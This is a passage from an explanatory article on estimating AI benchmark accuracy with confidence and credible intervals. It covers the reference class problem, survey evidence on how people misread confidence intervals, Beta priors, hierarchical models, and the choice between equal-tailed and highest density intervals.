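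Half of all nonparametric intervals are right, but among those from bubbles 0.5 metres apart, 5% are. An interval from bubbles that far apart belongs to both classes, and choosing which class's long-run rate to use for a single case is the *reference class problem*. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, illustrate it with the probability that an African-American woman named Jane will die of cancer. Women, African Americans and African-American women each have a different rate. Adding her profession or neighbourhood changes the rate further, and the narrowest class contains only Jane, who either will or won't die of cancer.

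Having several procedures for the same problem causes a similar difficulty. With bubbles 0.5 metres apart, a rescuer who gave 50% probability to each of the ± 0.25 metre and ± 1.46 metre intervals would have to give zero probability to the 2.4 metres inside the wider interval but outside the narrower one. Fisher warned in 1934 that Neyman's theory could lead to contradictory conclusions of this sort.

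The submarine problem is unusual, but Morey and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect in Student's *t* interval, the standard interval for an average when the analyst estimates the spread from the sample. If the sample is more spread out than the population, the interval is too wide and more likely to be right. With ten observations, 95% *t* intervals contain the true mean 99.8% of the time when the sample standard deviation is 1.4 times the true one. Analysts don't usually know the true standard deviation, but they can still divide intervals by width. Those wider than a chosen cutoff will be right more than 95% of the time, and the rest less often. This split doesn't meet the formal condition, though, because the difference from 95% can be arbitrarily small for some values of the true spread.

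### The case for 95%

The psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich defended the everyday reading in 2015. Morey and colleagues quote them as saying that someone who is "95% confident" in a statement means that it was randomly selected from a population of statements, 95% of which are accurate, and that there is no other basis for judging it.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, compare a confidence interval to a raffle ticket. Someone who holds one of 1,000 tickets says that her chance of having the winning number is 0.001. A 95% interval is like a ticket with a 0.95 chance of winning in a raffle that is never drawn, or a scratch card that nobody can scratch. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana accept that a particular interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and apply the 95% to the truth of the claim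 that it does. This distinction makes little difference, because the claim is true exactly when the interval contains the value. The scratch card comparison is more persuasive, because the card's result is already fixed and people still give it a probability.

Lee (2026) points out in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* that doctors use probabilities for facts that are already settled. Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have flu, and a test detects 75% of those cases but is also positive for 2% of the other patients. Then 7.5% of all these patients are true positives and 1.8% are false positives, so a patient who tests positive has an 81% chance of having flu. She either has it or doesn't, but a doctor would still use the 81%. However, the calculation starts from the share of patients who have flu, and a confidence interval is computed without any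 comparable figure, such as the share of models with each accuracy.

*Confidence as Forecast* (Lee, 2026) treats the 95% as a forecast that the interval is right. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the interval is right and 0 if it is wrong. For 95% intervals, always forecasting 95% gives an average penalty of 0.0475, the lowest of any constant forecast, compared with 0.05 for always forecasting 100%. In simulations of the submarine, always forecasting 50% gave an average penalty of 0.25, and using the width of the nonparametric interval to adjust the forecast reduced it to about 0.12. Lee therefore recommends using the confidence level by default and replacing it when a visible feature of the data predicts coverage in the same way whatever the true value is.

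Pawitan and colleagues ask when no such feature exists. They treat the confidence level as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the interval is right, and call the confidence *epistemic* if nobody could use the same data to find a better price. They prove that, under some technical conditions, confidence is epistemic for intervals based on a single continuous quantity that is *sufficient*, meaning that it contains all the information in the data about the parameter. The average of normally distributed measurements with a known spread is sufficient, but the midpoint between two bubbles isn't, because the distance between them also contains information. Calculating the coverage separately for each distance solves this problem, and for a central 50% interval it gives the same result as the Bayesian statistician's.

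In their reply to Miller and Ulrich, Morey and colleagues argue that analysts often have another basis for judging an interval, because relevant subsets are common. They also deny that the dispute is about the meaning of "probability". If an analyst calls an interval "95% bunky" whenever it comes from a procedure with 95% coverage, the same interval can be both 95% bunky and 99.8% bunky, because two procedures with different coverage can produce it. This happens even though "bunky" means nothing. Miller and Ulrich had offered a more careful wording, that the true mean lies in the interval if the sample is one of the 95% in which the estimate is close enough to the true mean. Morey and colleagues answer that "close enough" means that the interval contains the mean, so the statement repeats the definition of coverage.

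Lee, like Pawitan and colleagues, accepts that the submarine's 50% can be the wrong figure for a particular interval. They still disagree with Morey and colleagues about what to do when nobody can find a relevant subset. In that case Lee would use 95%, while Morey and colleagues hold that a probability for one interval has to come from something other than long-run frequency, such as a prior distribution. On either view, the coverage figure alone is not enough, and someone has to check what else the data contain.

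### Is a benchmark interval a troubling case?

An ordinary benchmark has no equivalent of the distance between the bubbles. If the questions are independent random draws, the number of correct answers is a sufficient statistic for population accuracy, and the Wald, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals all depend only on that number. The theorem by Pawitan and colleagues requires a continuous quantity, so it holds only approximately for counts, and the approximation improves with more questions.

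The everyday reading is also close to correct for someone with few prior opinions about the model. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* (Stephens, 2023) discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's argument about weighing a potato. If the weights in and around the interval seemed about equally likely beforehand, and no weight far away seemed enormously more likely, then after the measurement the usual 95% interval has about a 95% probability of containing the true weight. Stephens concludes that the supposed mistake is an assumption about prior beliefs. In the benchmark example, if a reader considered every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely before seeing 80 correct answers out of 100, they would then believe with about 95% probability that the accuracy is between 72.2% and 87.8%.

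That applies to a score of 80% when the reader knows nothing else about the model, but not to a perfect score, for which the Wald interval has zero width.

Knowledge about other models can matter even more. Suppose the company that buys models with scores of at least 80% tests 1,000 models with an accuracy of 70% and ten with an accuracy of 90%. About 16 of the weaker models will reach 80% by luck, and all ten stronger ones almost certainly will too. The company then buys about 26 models, and for the 16 weaker ones the whole Clopper–Pearson interval lies above the true accuracy. The procedure still has at least 95% coverage over all 1,010 models, but most of the intervals for the purchased models are wrong. A buyer who knew how rare the stronger models were could have predicted this.

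Selective publication has a similar effect. In the running example, 4.7% of Wald intervals lie entirely above the true accuracy of 80%. If the developer tested the model on five separate sets of 100 questions and published only the highest score, the published interval would be too high about 21% of the time. A reader can't detect this from the published score alone.

Runs on the same set of questions form another reference class. On the easier question set described earlier, most runs give a Wald interval that misses the population accuracy. Someone who has noticed that other models also do unusually well on this set has good reason to be much less than 95% sure of the interval.

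### What researchers believe about confidence intervals

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested how well psychologists understand the distinction. They described a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, and asked which of six statements followed logically from it. In their view, none did. The table shows the share of each group that marked each statement as true. The statements are paraphrased.

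| Statement about the true mean | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is above 0 with at least 95% probability | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| It equals 0 with less than 5% probability | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that it equals 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| It is between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| One can be 95% confident that it is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
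| If the experiment is repeated, it falls between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The sample consisted of 442 first-year students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers. Hoekstra and colleagues left out two researchers, one who had skipped an item and one who had marked an item both true and false. Of the remaining 594 people, 11 (about 2%) rejected all six statements. Researchers accepted 3.45 statements on average and first-year students 3.51, although the first-years had never taken a course in statistical inference.

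García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana object that the survey had no correct statements and no "don't know" option, so people who had never heard of confidence intervals had to guess, and their guesses counted as misinterpretations. They repeated the survey with 313 first-year and 158 master's students in Madrid and added two statements that they considered correct. First-years accepted the original and added statements at about the same rate, while master's students were more inclined to accept the added ones. When the researchers asked 144 of the master's students which items they would rather have skipped, 18 said all of them.

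If the defenders are right about what "95% confident" can mean, some of the answers that Hoekstra and colleagues marked as errors were reasonable, but that doesn't explain all of the results. A majority of every group accepted the last statement in the table, which treats the true mean as something that changes between experiments. Morey and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 151 respondents they classed as non-students. Of those who accepted that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, only 51% also accepted that it has at least a 95% probability of being above 0, although the second claim follows from the first. Seven of the 151 gave the pattern of answers that Miller and Ulrich's interpretation predicts.

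Later surveys, mostly in psychology and medicine, have found similar results. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies published between 1963 and 2024. About 12 of them, with more than 5,700 participants, examined how people interpret confidence intervals. In two Chinese surveys, around nine in ten participants accepted at least one false statement. Among American medical residents and nursing teachers, between 12% and 46% answered questions about confidence intervals correctly. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results into one error rate. Both the review and the original paper give the size of Hoekstra and colleagues' sample as 562 in one place and 596 in another, because the smaller number leaves out the 34 master's students.

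Lytsy and colleagues found that some survey designers had marked wrong answers as correct. In one survey, Greek medical residents got credit for saying there was a 95% likelihood that a true relative risk fell between 1.10 and 2.45. Lytsy and colleagues also reject one of the statements that García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana had added as correct, which gave a 0.95 probability that the true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The American Statistical Association published a statement on interpreting p-values in 2016, and Lytsy and colleagues ask it or a similar body to do the same for confidence intervals.

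## Credible intervals: a probability for the true accuracy

Suppose the company that tested 1,010 models knows that 1,000 of them have an accuracy of 70% and ten have an accuracy of 90%, but doesn't know which are which. One model scores 85 out of 100. A model with 90% accuracy gets exactly that score 3.3% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy gets it 0.025% of the time, so the company can expect 0.33 such scores from the ten stronger models and 0.25 from the 1,000 weaker ones. The probability that this model is one of the stronger ones is therefore 0.33/(0.33 + 0.25), or 57%. For a model that scored 80, the probability is 0.15%.

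The calculation applies *Bayes' rule*. It multiplies the share of models with each accuracy by the probability that a model with that accuracy would produce the observed score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An evaluator rarely knows those shares, and accuracy can take any value from 0 to 100%. Bayesian statisticians therefore replace the shares with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the accuracy before seeing the score. The resulting distribution is the *posterior*.

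### From 80 correct answers to an interval

Write $p(\mu)$ for the prior density of population accuracy and $x$ for the number of correct answers. Bayes' rule gives the posterior density

$$p(\mu \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \mu)\,p(\mu)}{\int_0^1 P(x \mid m)\,p(m)\,dm}.$$

The denominator only makes the total probability equal 1. For 80 correct answers out of 100 independent questions, $P(x \mid \mu)$ is proportional to $\mu^{80}(1-\mu)^{20}$. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Then $p(\mu) = 1$, so the posterior is proportional to the same expression.

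A *Beta distribution*, written Beta($a$, $b$), has density proportional to $\mu^{a-1}(1-\mu)^{b-1}$. The posterior here is Beta(81, 21), which has a mean of 81/102, or 79.4%, and a standard deviation of 4.0 points. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Many ranges do, and the usual choice leaves out 2.5% at each end. For Beta(81, 21), this interval runs from 71.1% to 86.6%.

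The uniform prior is itself a Beta distribution, Beta(1, 1). Any Beta($a$, $b$) prior combined with $k$ correct answers out of $n$ gives the posterior Beta($a+k$, $b+n-k$), with mean

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

The prior therefore has the same effect on this mean as $a$ extra correct answers and $b$ extra wrong ones.

### What the evaluator can now say

If the prior is uniform and the 100 questions are independent random draws from the population, there is a 95% probability that population accuracy lies between 71.1% and 86.6%. Neyman refused to make this kind of statement about a confidence interval. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes the difference as a reversal of roles, in which a credible interval's limits are fixed once the data are in and the analyst treats the parameter as random.

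The posterior also gives a probability of about 86% that population accuracy is above 75%, and so about 14% that it is not. The one-sided test of 75% described earlier gave almost the same figure, a 15% chance of 80 or more correct answers if population accuracy is 75%. Stephens shows that the two figures agree when measurements are normally distributed and the prior is sufficiently spread out. However, the test's 15% is a probability of data given an accuracy, while the posterior's 14% is a probability of an accuracy given the data.

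Both conditions in the evaluator's statement matter. In the earlier example with 20 reading passages, a score of 80% amounts to only 16 successes in 20 trials, so the posterior is Beta(17, 5) and the interval runs from 58.1% to 91.8%. Wrongly assuming independence makes a credible interval too narrow, just as it does a confidence interval.

### The prior at work

The *Jeffreys prior*, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, is Beta(½, ½). It gives somewhat more weight than the uniform prior to accuracies near 0% and 100%, and leads to the same conclusions whether the analyst works with accuracies or odds.

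An informed prior might come from an earlier version of the model that answered 70 of 100 similar questions correctly. The evaluator expects the new version to resemble it only loosely, so they count each old answer as a fifth of a new one, which gives a Beta(14, 6) prior.

| Method | Correct and wrong answers added by the prior | Interval for 80 of 100 | Interval for 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1 and 1 | 71.1% to 86.6% | 48.2% to 94.0% |
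| Jeffreys prior | ½ and ½ | 71.4% to 86.9% | 49.7% to 95.6% |
| Informed prior | 14 and 6 | 70.6% to 85.2% | 56.5% to 87.3% |
| Wilson confidence interval | none | 71.1% to 86.7% | 49.0% to 94.3% |

With 100 questions, the choice among these priors moves either limit by less than two points. With ten questions, the informed prior has twice the weight of the data. It narrows the interval from about 46 points to 31 and moves the posterior mean to 73.3%, closer to the old model's 70% than to the new model's 80%.

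### Is the prior arbitrary?

Two evaluators with the same 80 correct answers can report different credible intervals if they choose different priors, and a developer who wants a good result could choose a favourable one. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that a subjective prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias, and they use uniform priors so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars.

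A uniform prior is also an assumption. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, guessing gives an accuracy of 25%, and a uniform prior puts a quarter of its probability below that. In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators often can't defend the assumption that all performance levels are equally likely. They prefer mildly informative priors, which favour plausible values weakly enough for data to overturn them. They answer the charge of subjectivity by arguing that other researchers can criticise an explicit prior. They also recommend *prior predictive checks*, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior alone and sees whether they look reasonable.

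A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with several priors and reports how much the answer changes. If the evaluator gave the old model's 100 answers full weight, the prior would be Beta(70, 30) and the interval for 80 correct answers out of 100 would run from 68.8% to 80.7%, compared with 70.6% to 85.2% at one-fifth weight. Under all the priors considered here, accuracy is above 65% with high probability, but whether 85% is plausible depends on how much weight the old model's results get.

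That weight is hard to choose. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, tested its effect by simulating eight models on 30 questions and altering each model's success probabilities slightly to imitate an update. They used runs of the old models as prior data for ranking the updated ones. One to four old runs improved the ranking when there were only a few new runs, but the advantage over a uniform prior disappeared after about five new runs. With eight or sixteen old runs, the ranking eventually became worse than with the uniform prior, because the old results outweighed the new ones. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a lighter use of prior data, such as entering a single run at temperature 0 as one extra answer per question.

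### Why the Wilson interval is almost the same

For 80 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson interval and the credible interval with a uniform prior differ by about 0.02 percentage points at the upper end and 0.03 at the lower. Both use the same binomial probabilities, and the uniform prior pulls the interval towards 50% much as the Wilson formula does.

The Clopper–Pearson limits are also exactly percentiles of beta distributions. The lower limit is the accuracy at which the chance of 80 or more correct answers is 2.5%. For any accuracy $p$, that chance equals the probability that Beta(80, 21) assigns to values below $p$, so the lower limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(80, 21). Similarly, the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(81, 20). The uniform prior gives Beta(81, 21) for both ends, so the lower credible limit is the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for 81 correct out of 101, and the upper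 credible limit is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 80 out of 101. Both lie inside the Clopper–Pearson interval for the actual data. The parameters of the Jeffreys posterior, Beta(80.5, 20.5), are halfway between those of the two Clopper–Pearson distributions.

In the earlier thought experiment with 1,000 teams, the credible interval with a uniform prior contains the true accuracy of 80% when a team scores from 73% to 87%. The Wilson interval contains it for the same scores, so both intervals are right for 941 teams. Brown and colleagues found the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals so similar that they recommend either one for 40 trials or fewer. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) also describes the Jeffreys prior as giving approximately correct coverage even for moderate sample sizes.

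Confidence and credible intervals are so close numerically that mislabelling is easy to miss. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) computes error bars for accuracy from a Bayesian posterior and calls them 95% confidence intervals.

The methods give different limits at extreme scores, particularly on short tests. If a model answers ten out of ten correctly, the lower limit is 72.2% with the Wilson formula, 71.5% with a uniform prior and 78.3% with the Jeffreys prior. With 100 out of 100, the lower limits are 96.3%, 96.4% and 97.5%. The limits from the two priors then differ by only about a point, but they imply maximum error rates of 3.6% and 2.5%, which could matter to someone worried about rare failures.

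Strong priors cause larger differences. With the informed prior from the table, a perfect score of ten out of ten gives an interval from 64.2% to only 92.0%. An evaluator who trusts the old results may consider that upper limit reasonable, but readers should not confuse this interval with a Wilson interval.

### Right 95% of the time, averaged over the prior

A credible interval does come with a long-run guarantee, but the repetition is different from Neyman's. Imagine a long series of models whose accuracies follow the prior. Each model takes a 100-question test, and the evaluator computes a 95% credible interval from its score. Among the models that score 80, the accuracies follow the posterior for 80 correct answers, so 95% of them lie inside the interval. The same is true for every other score, so the intervals are right 95% of the time overall. Now sort the same models by accuracy. If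 $C(\mu)$ is the coverage for models with accuracy $\mu$, then

$$\int_0^1 C(\mu)\,p(\mu)\,d\mu = 0.95.$$

Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, prove this for credible intervals in general, assuming the probability model for the data is right. An earlier paper, *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, proves the same theorem and extends it to some priors whose total probability is infinite.

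Coverage at a single true accuracy can be far from the average coverage. Harris and Breheny give an example with one normal measurement of standard deviation 1 and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 80% credible interval has about 93% coverage when the true value is 0 and about 43% when it is 2. On the 100-question benchmark, the informed prior Beta(14, 6) gives 97.1% coverage for a model whose accuracy is 70% and 96.0% at 80%. Coverage falls to 87.6% at 90% and 61.6% at 95%, because the prior gives little probability to accuracies that high. A developer whose models usually improve a lot between versions would publish many intervals that are too low.

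Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, examine how often a laboratory's intervals contain the true value over a series of different studies. Exact 95% confidence intervals do so in 95% of studies, whatever mix of true values the laboratory encounters. 95% credible intervals match that rate only if the prior matches the mix, but they can be much shorter. In 500,000 simulated studies, most with effects near zero, confidence intervals averaged 0.62 in length, and credible intervals with the correct prior averaged 0.33. Priors that underestimated how often effects were near zero gave 95.8% and 97.3% coverage, while priors that overestimated it gave 89.8% and 91.7%. They conclude that an overly spread-out prior is much safer than an overconfident one. They also suggest using earlier studies to estimate the mix, which moves the prior closer to the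 actual mix as results accumulate.

In their main simulation with independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the credible intervals used as a prior. The theorem therefore guaranteed that the intervals' average coverage would match the nominal level at every sample size, apart from simulation error. The Wilson interval had no such guarantee but still did well.

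In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues tested what happens when the prior is wrong. They kept the uniform prior in the analysis but drew the true accuracies from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) or Beta(20, 100), which centre on 50%, 83% and 17% respectively. The credible intervals became too wide, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Their coverage generally did not fall below that of the Wald interval. This is good evidence for using a uniform prior on a single accuracy. The tests did not include an overconfident prior, which was the dangerous case in Gustafson and Greenland's simulations.

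### Repeated runs and fixed-benchmark accuracy

The intervals so far have been for population accuracy, but Hariri and colleagues use credible intervals for accuracy on a fixed benchmark. They run a model several times on the same questions and give each question its own success probability, with a uniform prior. If question $i$ gets $s_i$ correct answers in $R$ runs, its posterior is Beta($1+s_i$, $1+R-s_i$). They report the posterior mean and standard deviation of the average success probability across the questions. The method also handles answers with several grades, such as partial credit.

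Hariri and colleagues designed their method mainly for ranking models, as a replacement for *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. With a uniform prior and the same number of runs for each model, ranking by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking by average score. The intervals show which differences in that order are too small to trust. The researchers ran 20 models 80 times on each of four sets of mathematics competition problems. When they let models share a rank if the uncertainty was too large to separate them, the 20 models occupied 11 to 14 distinct ranks, depending on the competition. In a simulation with 30 questions and two models whose true accuracies were 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 runs put them in the right order 83.7% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 runs.

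As an estimate of the accuracy itself, the posterior mean needs care. A uniform prior on each question adds one correct and one wrong answer *per question*, or 200 extra answers on a 100-question benchmark. For an average score of $\bar S$ over $R$ runs, the posterior mean is

$$\frac{R\bar S + 1}{R+2}.$$

For the invented benchmark, whose fixed-benchmark accuracy is 80%, this gives:

| Runs, averaging 80% | Posterior mean | Approximate 95% credible interval |
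|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 55.4% to 64.6% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 73.2% to 76.8% |
| 80 | 79.3% | 78.7% to 79.8% |

None of the three intervals contains 80%, because 100 independent uniform priors together amount to a strong prior on the average. Before any data, they put 95% of the probability for fixed-benchmark accuracy between about 44% and 56%. A prior predictive check would reveal this. The resulting shift toward 50% is the same for any two models with the same average score and number of runs, so it doesn't undermine the rankings. But a developer should not publish the one-run interval as an estimate of accuracy.

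Other researchers use posteriors for individual questions directly. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same Beta formula to calculate the probability that one model is more likely than another to answer a given question correctly. If a model answers a question correctly in five out of ten runs, the 95% interval for its success probability on that question is 23% to 77%, so ten runs give only a rough estimate for any one question. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compares two models on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Repeated runs showed that the first model won with a probability above 75% on 23 prompts and the second on about 20 others, with no consistent winner on the rest. A single run, in which the first model won on 41 prompts, makes the models look interchangeable. Because the posterior updates after every answer, the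 evaluator can use the next run on the prompt whose outcome is least certain.

### Hierarchical models

With a separate prior for every question or subject, the results on one don't inform the estimates for the others. A *hierarchical model* treats their success probabilities as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. Each estimate then moves towards the group's average, especially where there is little data. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

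Luettgau and colleagues apply the approach to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, using 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their 95% credible intervals are 44% to 49% for coding accuracy and 83% to 85% for reasoning accuracy. Each interval is for accuracy on questions like those in its group, and 1,000 of the 1,257 coding questions come from a single data-science benchmark.

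The hierarchical model also gives an interval for overall performance, defined as the centre of the distribution from which the two subject accuracies come. This differs from the average over all 8,025 answers, which is about 78% because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two subject accuracies. Its interval is wide enough to span both, because two subjects provide little information about the centre of a distribution of subjects.

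The example also shows why even a prior described as mildly informative needs checking. Luettgau and colleagues work with log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and their prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between subjects is below 0.2. Near an accuracy of 50%, that is about five percentage points, yet the two subjects were 37 points apart. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior here, but with ten questions per subject, the prior would have pulled the two estimates almost together. This matters because Luettgau and colleagues particularly recommend the method for small data sets.

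They also tested four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time, much like the 80 invented questions with a fixed outcome. They fitted a statistical model that draws a separate success probability for each attempted task from a Beta distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution. It fitted the results better than a model without this extra variation. Estimating the spread from the data also avoids the problem with independent uniform priors, because the fitted distribution can place most success probabilities close to 0 or 1.

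## Equal-tailed and highest density intervals

For 80 correct answers out of 100 and a uniform prior, there are infinitely many 95% credible intervals, because an evaluator can split the excluded 5% of probability between the two ends in any proportion. The ranges from 0% to about 86%, from about 73% to 100%, and from 71.1% to 86.6% all qualify. Evaluators can follow either of two conventions to choose one. The *equal-tailed interval* leaves out 2.5% at each end, which gives the range from 71.1% to 86.6%. The *highest density interval* (HDI) consists of the accuracies with the highest posterior density that together hold 95% of the probability. Density is probability per unit of accuracy, so it is high where a narrow range of accuracies holds a lot of probability.

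### How to compute each interval

Write $F(\mu)$ for the posterior probability that population accuracy is $\mu$ or less. The 95% equal-tailed interval runs from $F^{-1}(0.025)$ to $F^{-1}(0.975)$, the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the posterior. The highest density region is the set

$$\{\mu : p(\mu \mid x) \ge k\},$$

with the threshold $k$ chosen so that the set has a probability of 95%. *Highest Posterior Density Intervals of Unimodal Distributions* (2024) credits the formal definition to the statisticians George Box and George Tiao in 1965. On a graph of the density, it amounts to lowering a horizontal line until the part of the curve above the line covers 95% of the area.

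If the posterior has one peak, this region is a single interval, and it is also the shortest 95% interval. Liu, Gelman and Zheng (2013), in *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals*, set up the search for it as a minimisation. Let $\delta$ be the probability left below the interval, anywhere from 0 to 0.05. The length is then

$$F^{-1}(0.95+\delta) - F^{-1}(\delta),$$

and its derivative with respect to $\delta$ is one over the density at the upper limit minus one over the density at the lower limit. The derivative is zero only where the two densities are equal. If the density were higher at the upper limit, the evaluator could give up a strip at the bottom and recover the same probability with a narrower strip at the top.

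For a score of 80 out of 100, the HDI is 71.5% to 87.0%, with 3.1% of the probability below it and 1.9% above. It lies about 0.4 points higher than the equal-tailed interval and is less than 0.1 points shorter. If the 1,000 teams from the earlier thought experiment all reported HDIs, 955 of the intervals would contain the true accuracy of 80%, compared with 941 for equal-tailed intervals. Averaged over the uniform prior, both kinds of interval have exactly 95% coverage.

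### A perfect score

Now suppose a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(21, 1), which has density $21\mu^{20}$ and $F(\mu) = \mu^{21}$. The equal-tailed limits are

$$0.025^{1/21} = 83.9\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.975^{1/21} = 99.9\%.$$

The density rises all the way to 100%, so the HDI leaves out 5% of the probability, all of it at the lower end. It runs from $0.05^{1/21}$, or 86.7%, to 100%.

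The equal-tailed interval therefore includes 84% but leaves out 100%, where the density is about 33 times as high. The psychologist John Kruschke prefers HDIs for this reason. In *Why to use highest density intervals instead of equal tailed intervals* (2012), he discusses data a reader sent him on hospital-acquired bed sores, in which many hospitals with no cases had intervals that started above zero. He guessed that the publisher had used equal-tailed credible intervals. For zero successes in ten trials and a uniform prior, he gives an equal-tailed interval of 0.23% to 28.49% and an HDI of 0% to 23.84%.

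The difference matters most when someone uses the interval to decide whether a particular value is still credible, a practice that Kruschke examines in *decisions from posterior distributions* (2013). An evaluator who rejects every accuracy outside the equal-tailed interval will reject 100% after 20 perfect answers, and even after a million. On a 20-question test, the upper limit of an equal-tailed interval is never above 99.88%, so the interval always excludes a true accuracy of 99.9%. A model with that accuracy gets a perfect score in 98% of runs on fresh questions, and the HDI for a perfect score contains 99.9%.

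The HDI does worse at the lower end. A model with 85% accuracy gets 20 out of 20 about 4% of the time, and the HDI then misses the true value while the equal-tailed interval contains it. After a perfect score, there is a 5% probability that accuracy is below the HDI's lower limit of 86.7%, but only a 2.5% probability that it is below the equal-tailed limit of 83.9%. The HDI's higher limit is not better news for someone who cares mainly about how bad the model could be, because both intervals come from the same data.

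The peak at 100% also depends on the prior. With the informed Beta(14, 6) prior from the earlier example, 20 correct answers out of 20 give a posterior that peaks at 87%, and neither interval reaches 100%. Even with the uniform prior, a single wrong answer makes the density at 100% zero.

### Changing the scale

Analysts often work with the log-odds of a correct answer, $\lambda = \ln\big(\mu/(1-\mu)\big)$, as Luettgau and colleagues do in their hierarchical models. Converting accuracies to log-odds preserves their order, so 2.5% of the posterior probability still lies below the converted lower limit and 2.5% above the converted upper limit. For 20 out of 20, the equal-tailed interval in log-odds is 1.65 to 6.72, which converts back to the same 83.9% to 99.9%.

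Density doesn't carry over in this way, because the conversion stretches some parts of the scale more than others. An accuracy of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, 99.9% has 6.9 and 100% is infinitely far away. The posterior puts 19% of its probability between 99% and 100%, and on the log-odds scale that 19% is spread over an infinite length. The exact rule is

$$p(\lambda \mid x) = p(\mu \mid x)\,\mu(1-\mu).$$

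For a perfect score on 20 questions, the density of the log-odds is therefore proportional to $\mu^{21}(1-\mu)$. It peaks at an accuracy of 95.5% and falls towards zero near 100%. The HDI in log-odds is 1.39 to 6.23, which converts back to an accuracy of 80.1% to 99.8%.

| Interval, expressed as accuracy | 80 out of 100 | 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed, computed on either scale | 71.1% to 86.6% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
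| HDI computed on accuracy | 71.5% to 87.0% | 86.7% to 100% |
| HDI computed on log-odds | 70.9% to 86.5% | 80.1% to 99.8% |

For the perfect score, computing the HDI on the log-odds scale removes its main advantage. The resulting interval excludes 100% and includes accuracies between 80.1% and 83.9%, which even the equal-tailed interval excludes.

Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, show how this can change a decision. In their invented example, a hamster correctly judges whether cheese is safe in 32 of 47 trials. Its three owners count any success rate from 47% to 53% as guessing, and reject guessing only if the 95% HDI lies wholly outside that range. They have the same data and the same prior, but each computes the HDI on a different scale. The first uses the probability of success, gets 54.2% to 80.0%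 and comfortably rejects guessing. The second uses log-odds and only just rejects it. The third uses odds, $\mu/(1-\mu)$, and gets 1.02 to 3.61, equivalent to 50.5% to 78.3%. This overlaps the guessing range, so the third owner withholds judgment.

Etz and colleagues conclude that density is a poor guide to which values are plausible, and they recommend equal-tailed intervals for such decisions. Kruschke accepts the mathematics but replies, in a textbook passage he quotes under the 2012 post, that in most applications the data give the parameter a meaningful scale, and that the HDI has meaning on that scale. His reply is fairly convincing for benchmark accuracy, which almost everyone reads as the percentage of questions answered correctly. It is weaker for quantities without an agreed scale, such as the difference between two models, which one evaluator may report in percentage points and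 another as an odds ratio. In either case, an evaluator who fits a model in log-odds should convert the results to accuracy before computing an HDI.

### Limits from simulated draws

Beta posteriors have formulas, but for more complicated models the software usually produces many random draws from the posterior. If 1,000 draws are sorted from lowest to highest, the limits of the 95% equal-tailed interval are roughly the 25th and 975th draws. For the 95% HDI, the evaluator measures the distance from the 1st draw to the 950th, from the 2nd to the 951st and so on, and keeps the shortest interval. If the accuracy can reach 100%, random draws will come close to 100% without reaching it, so Liu and colleagues add the boundary to the list of draws.

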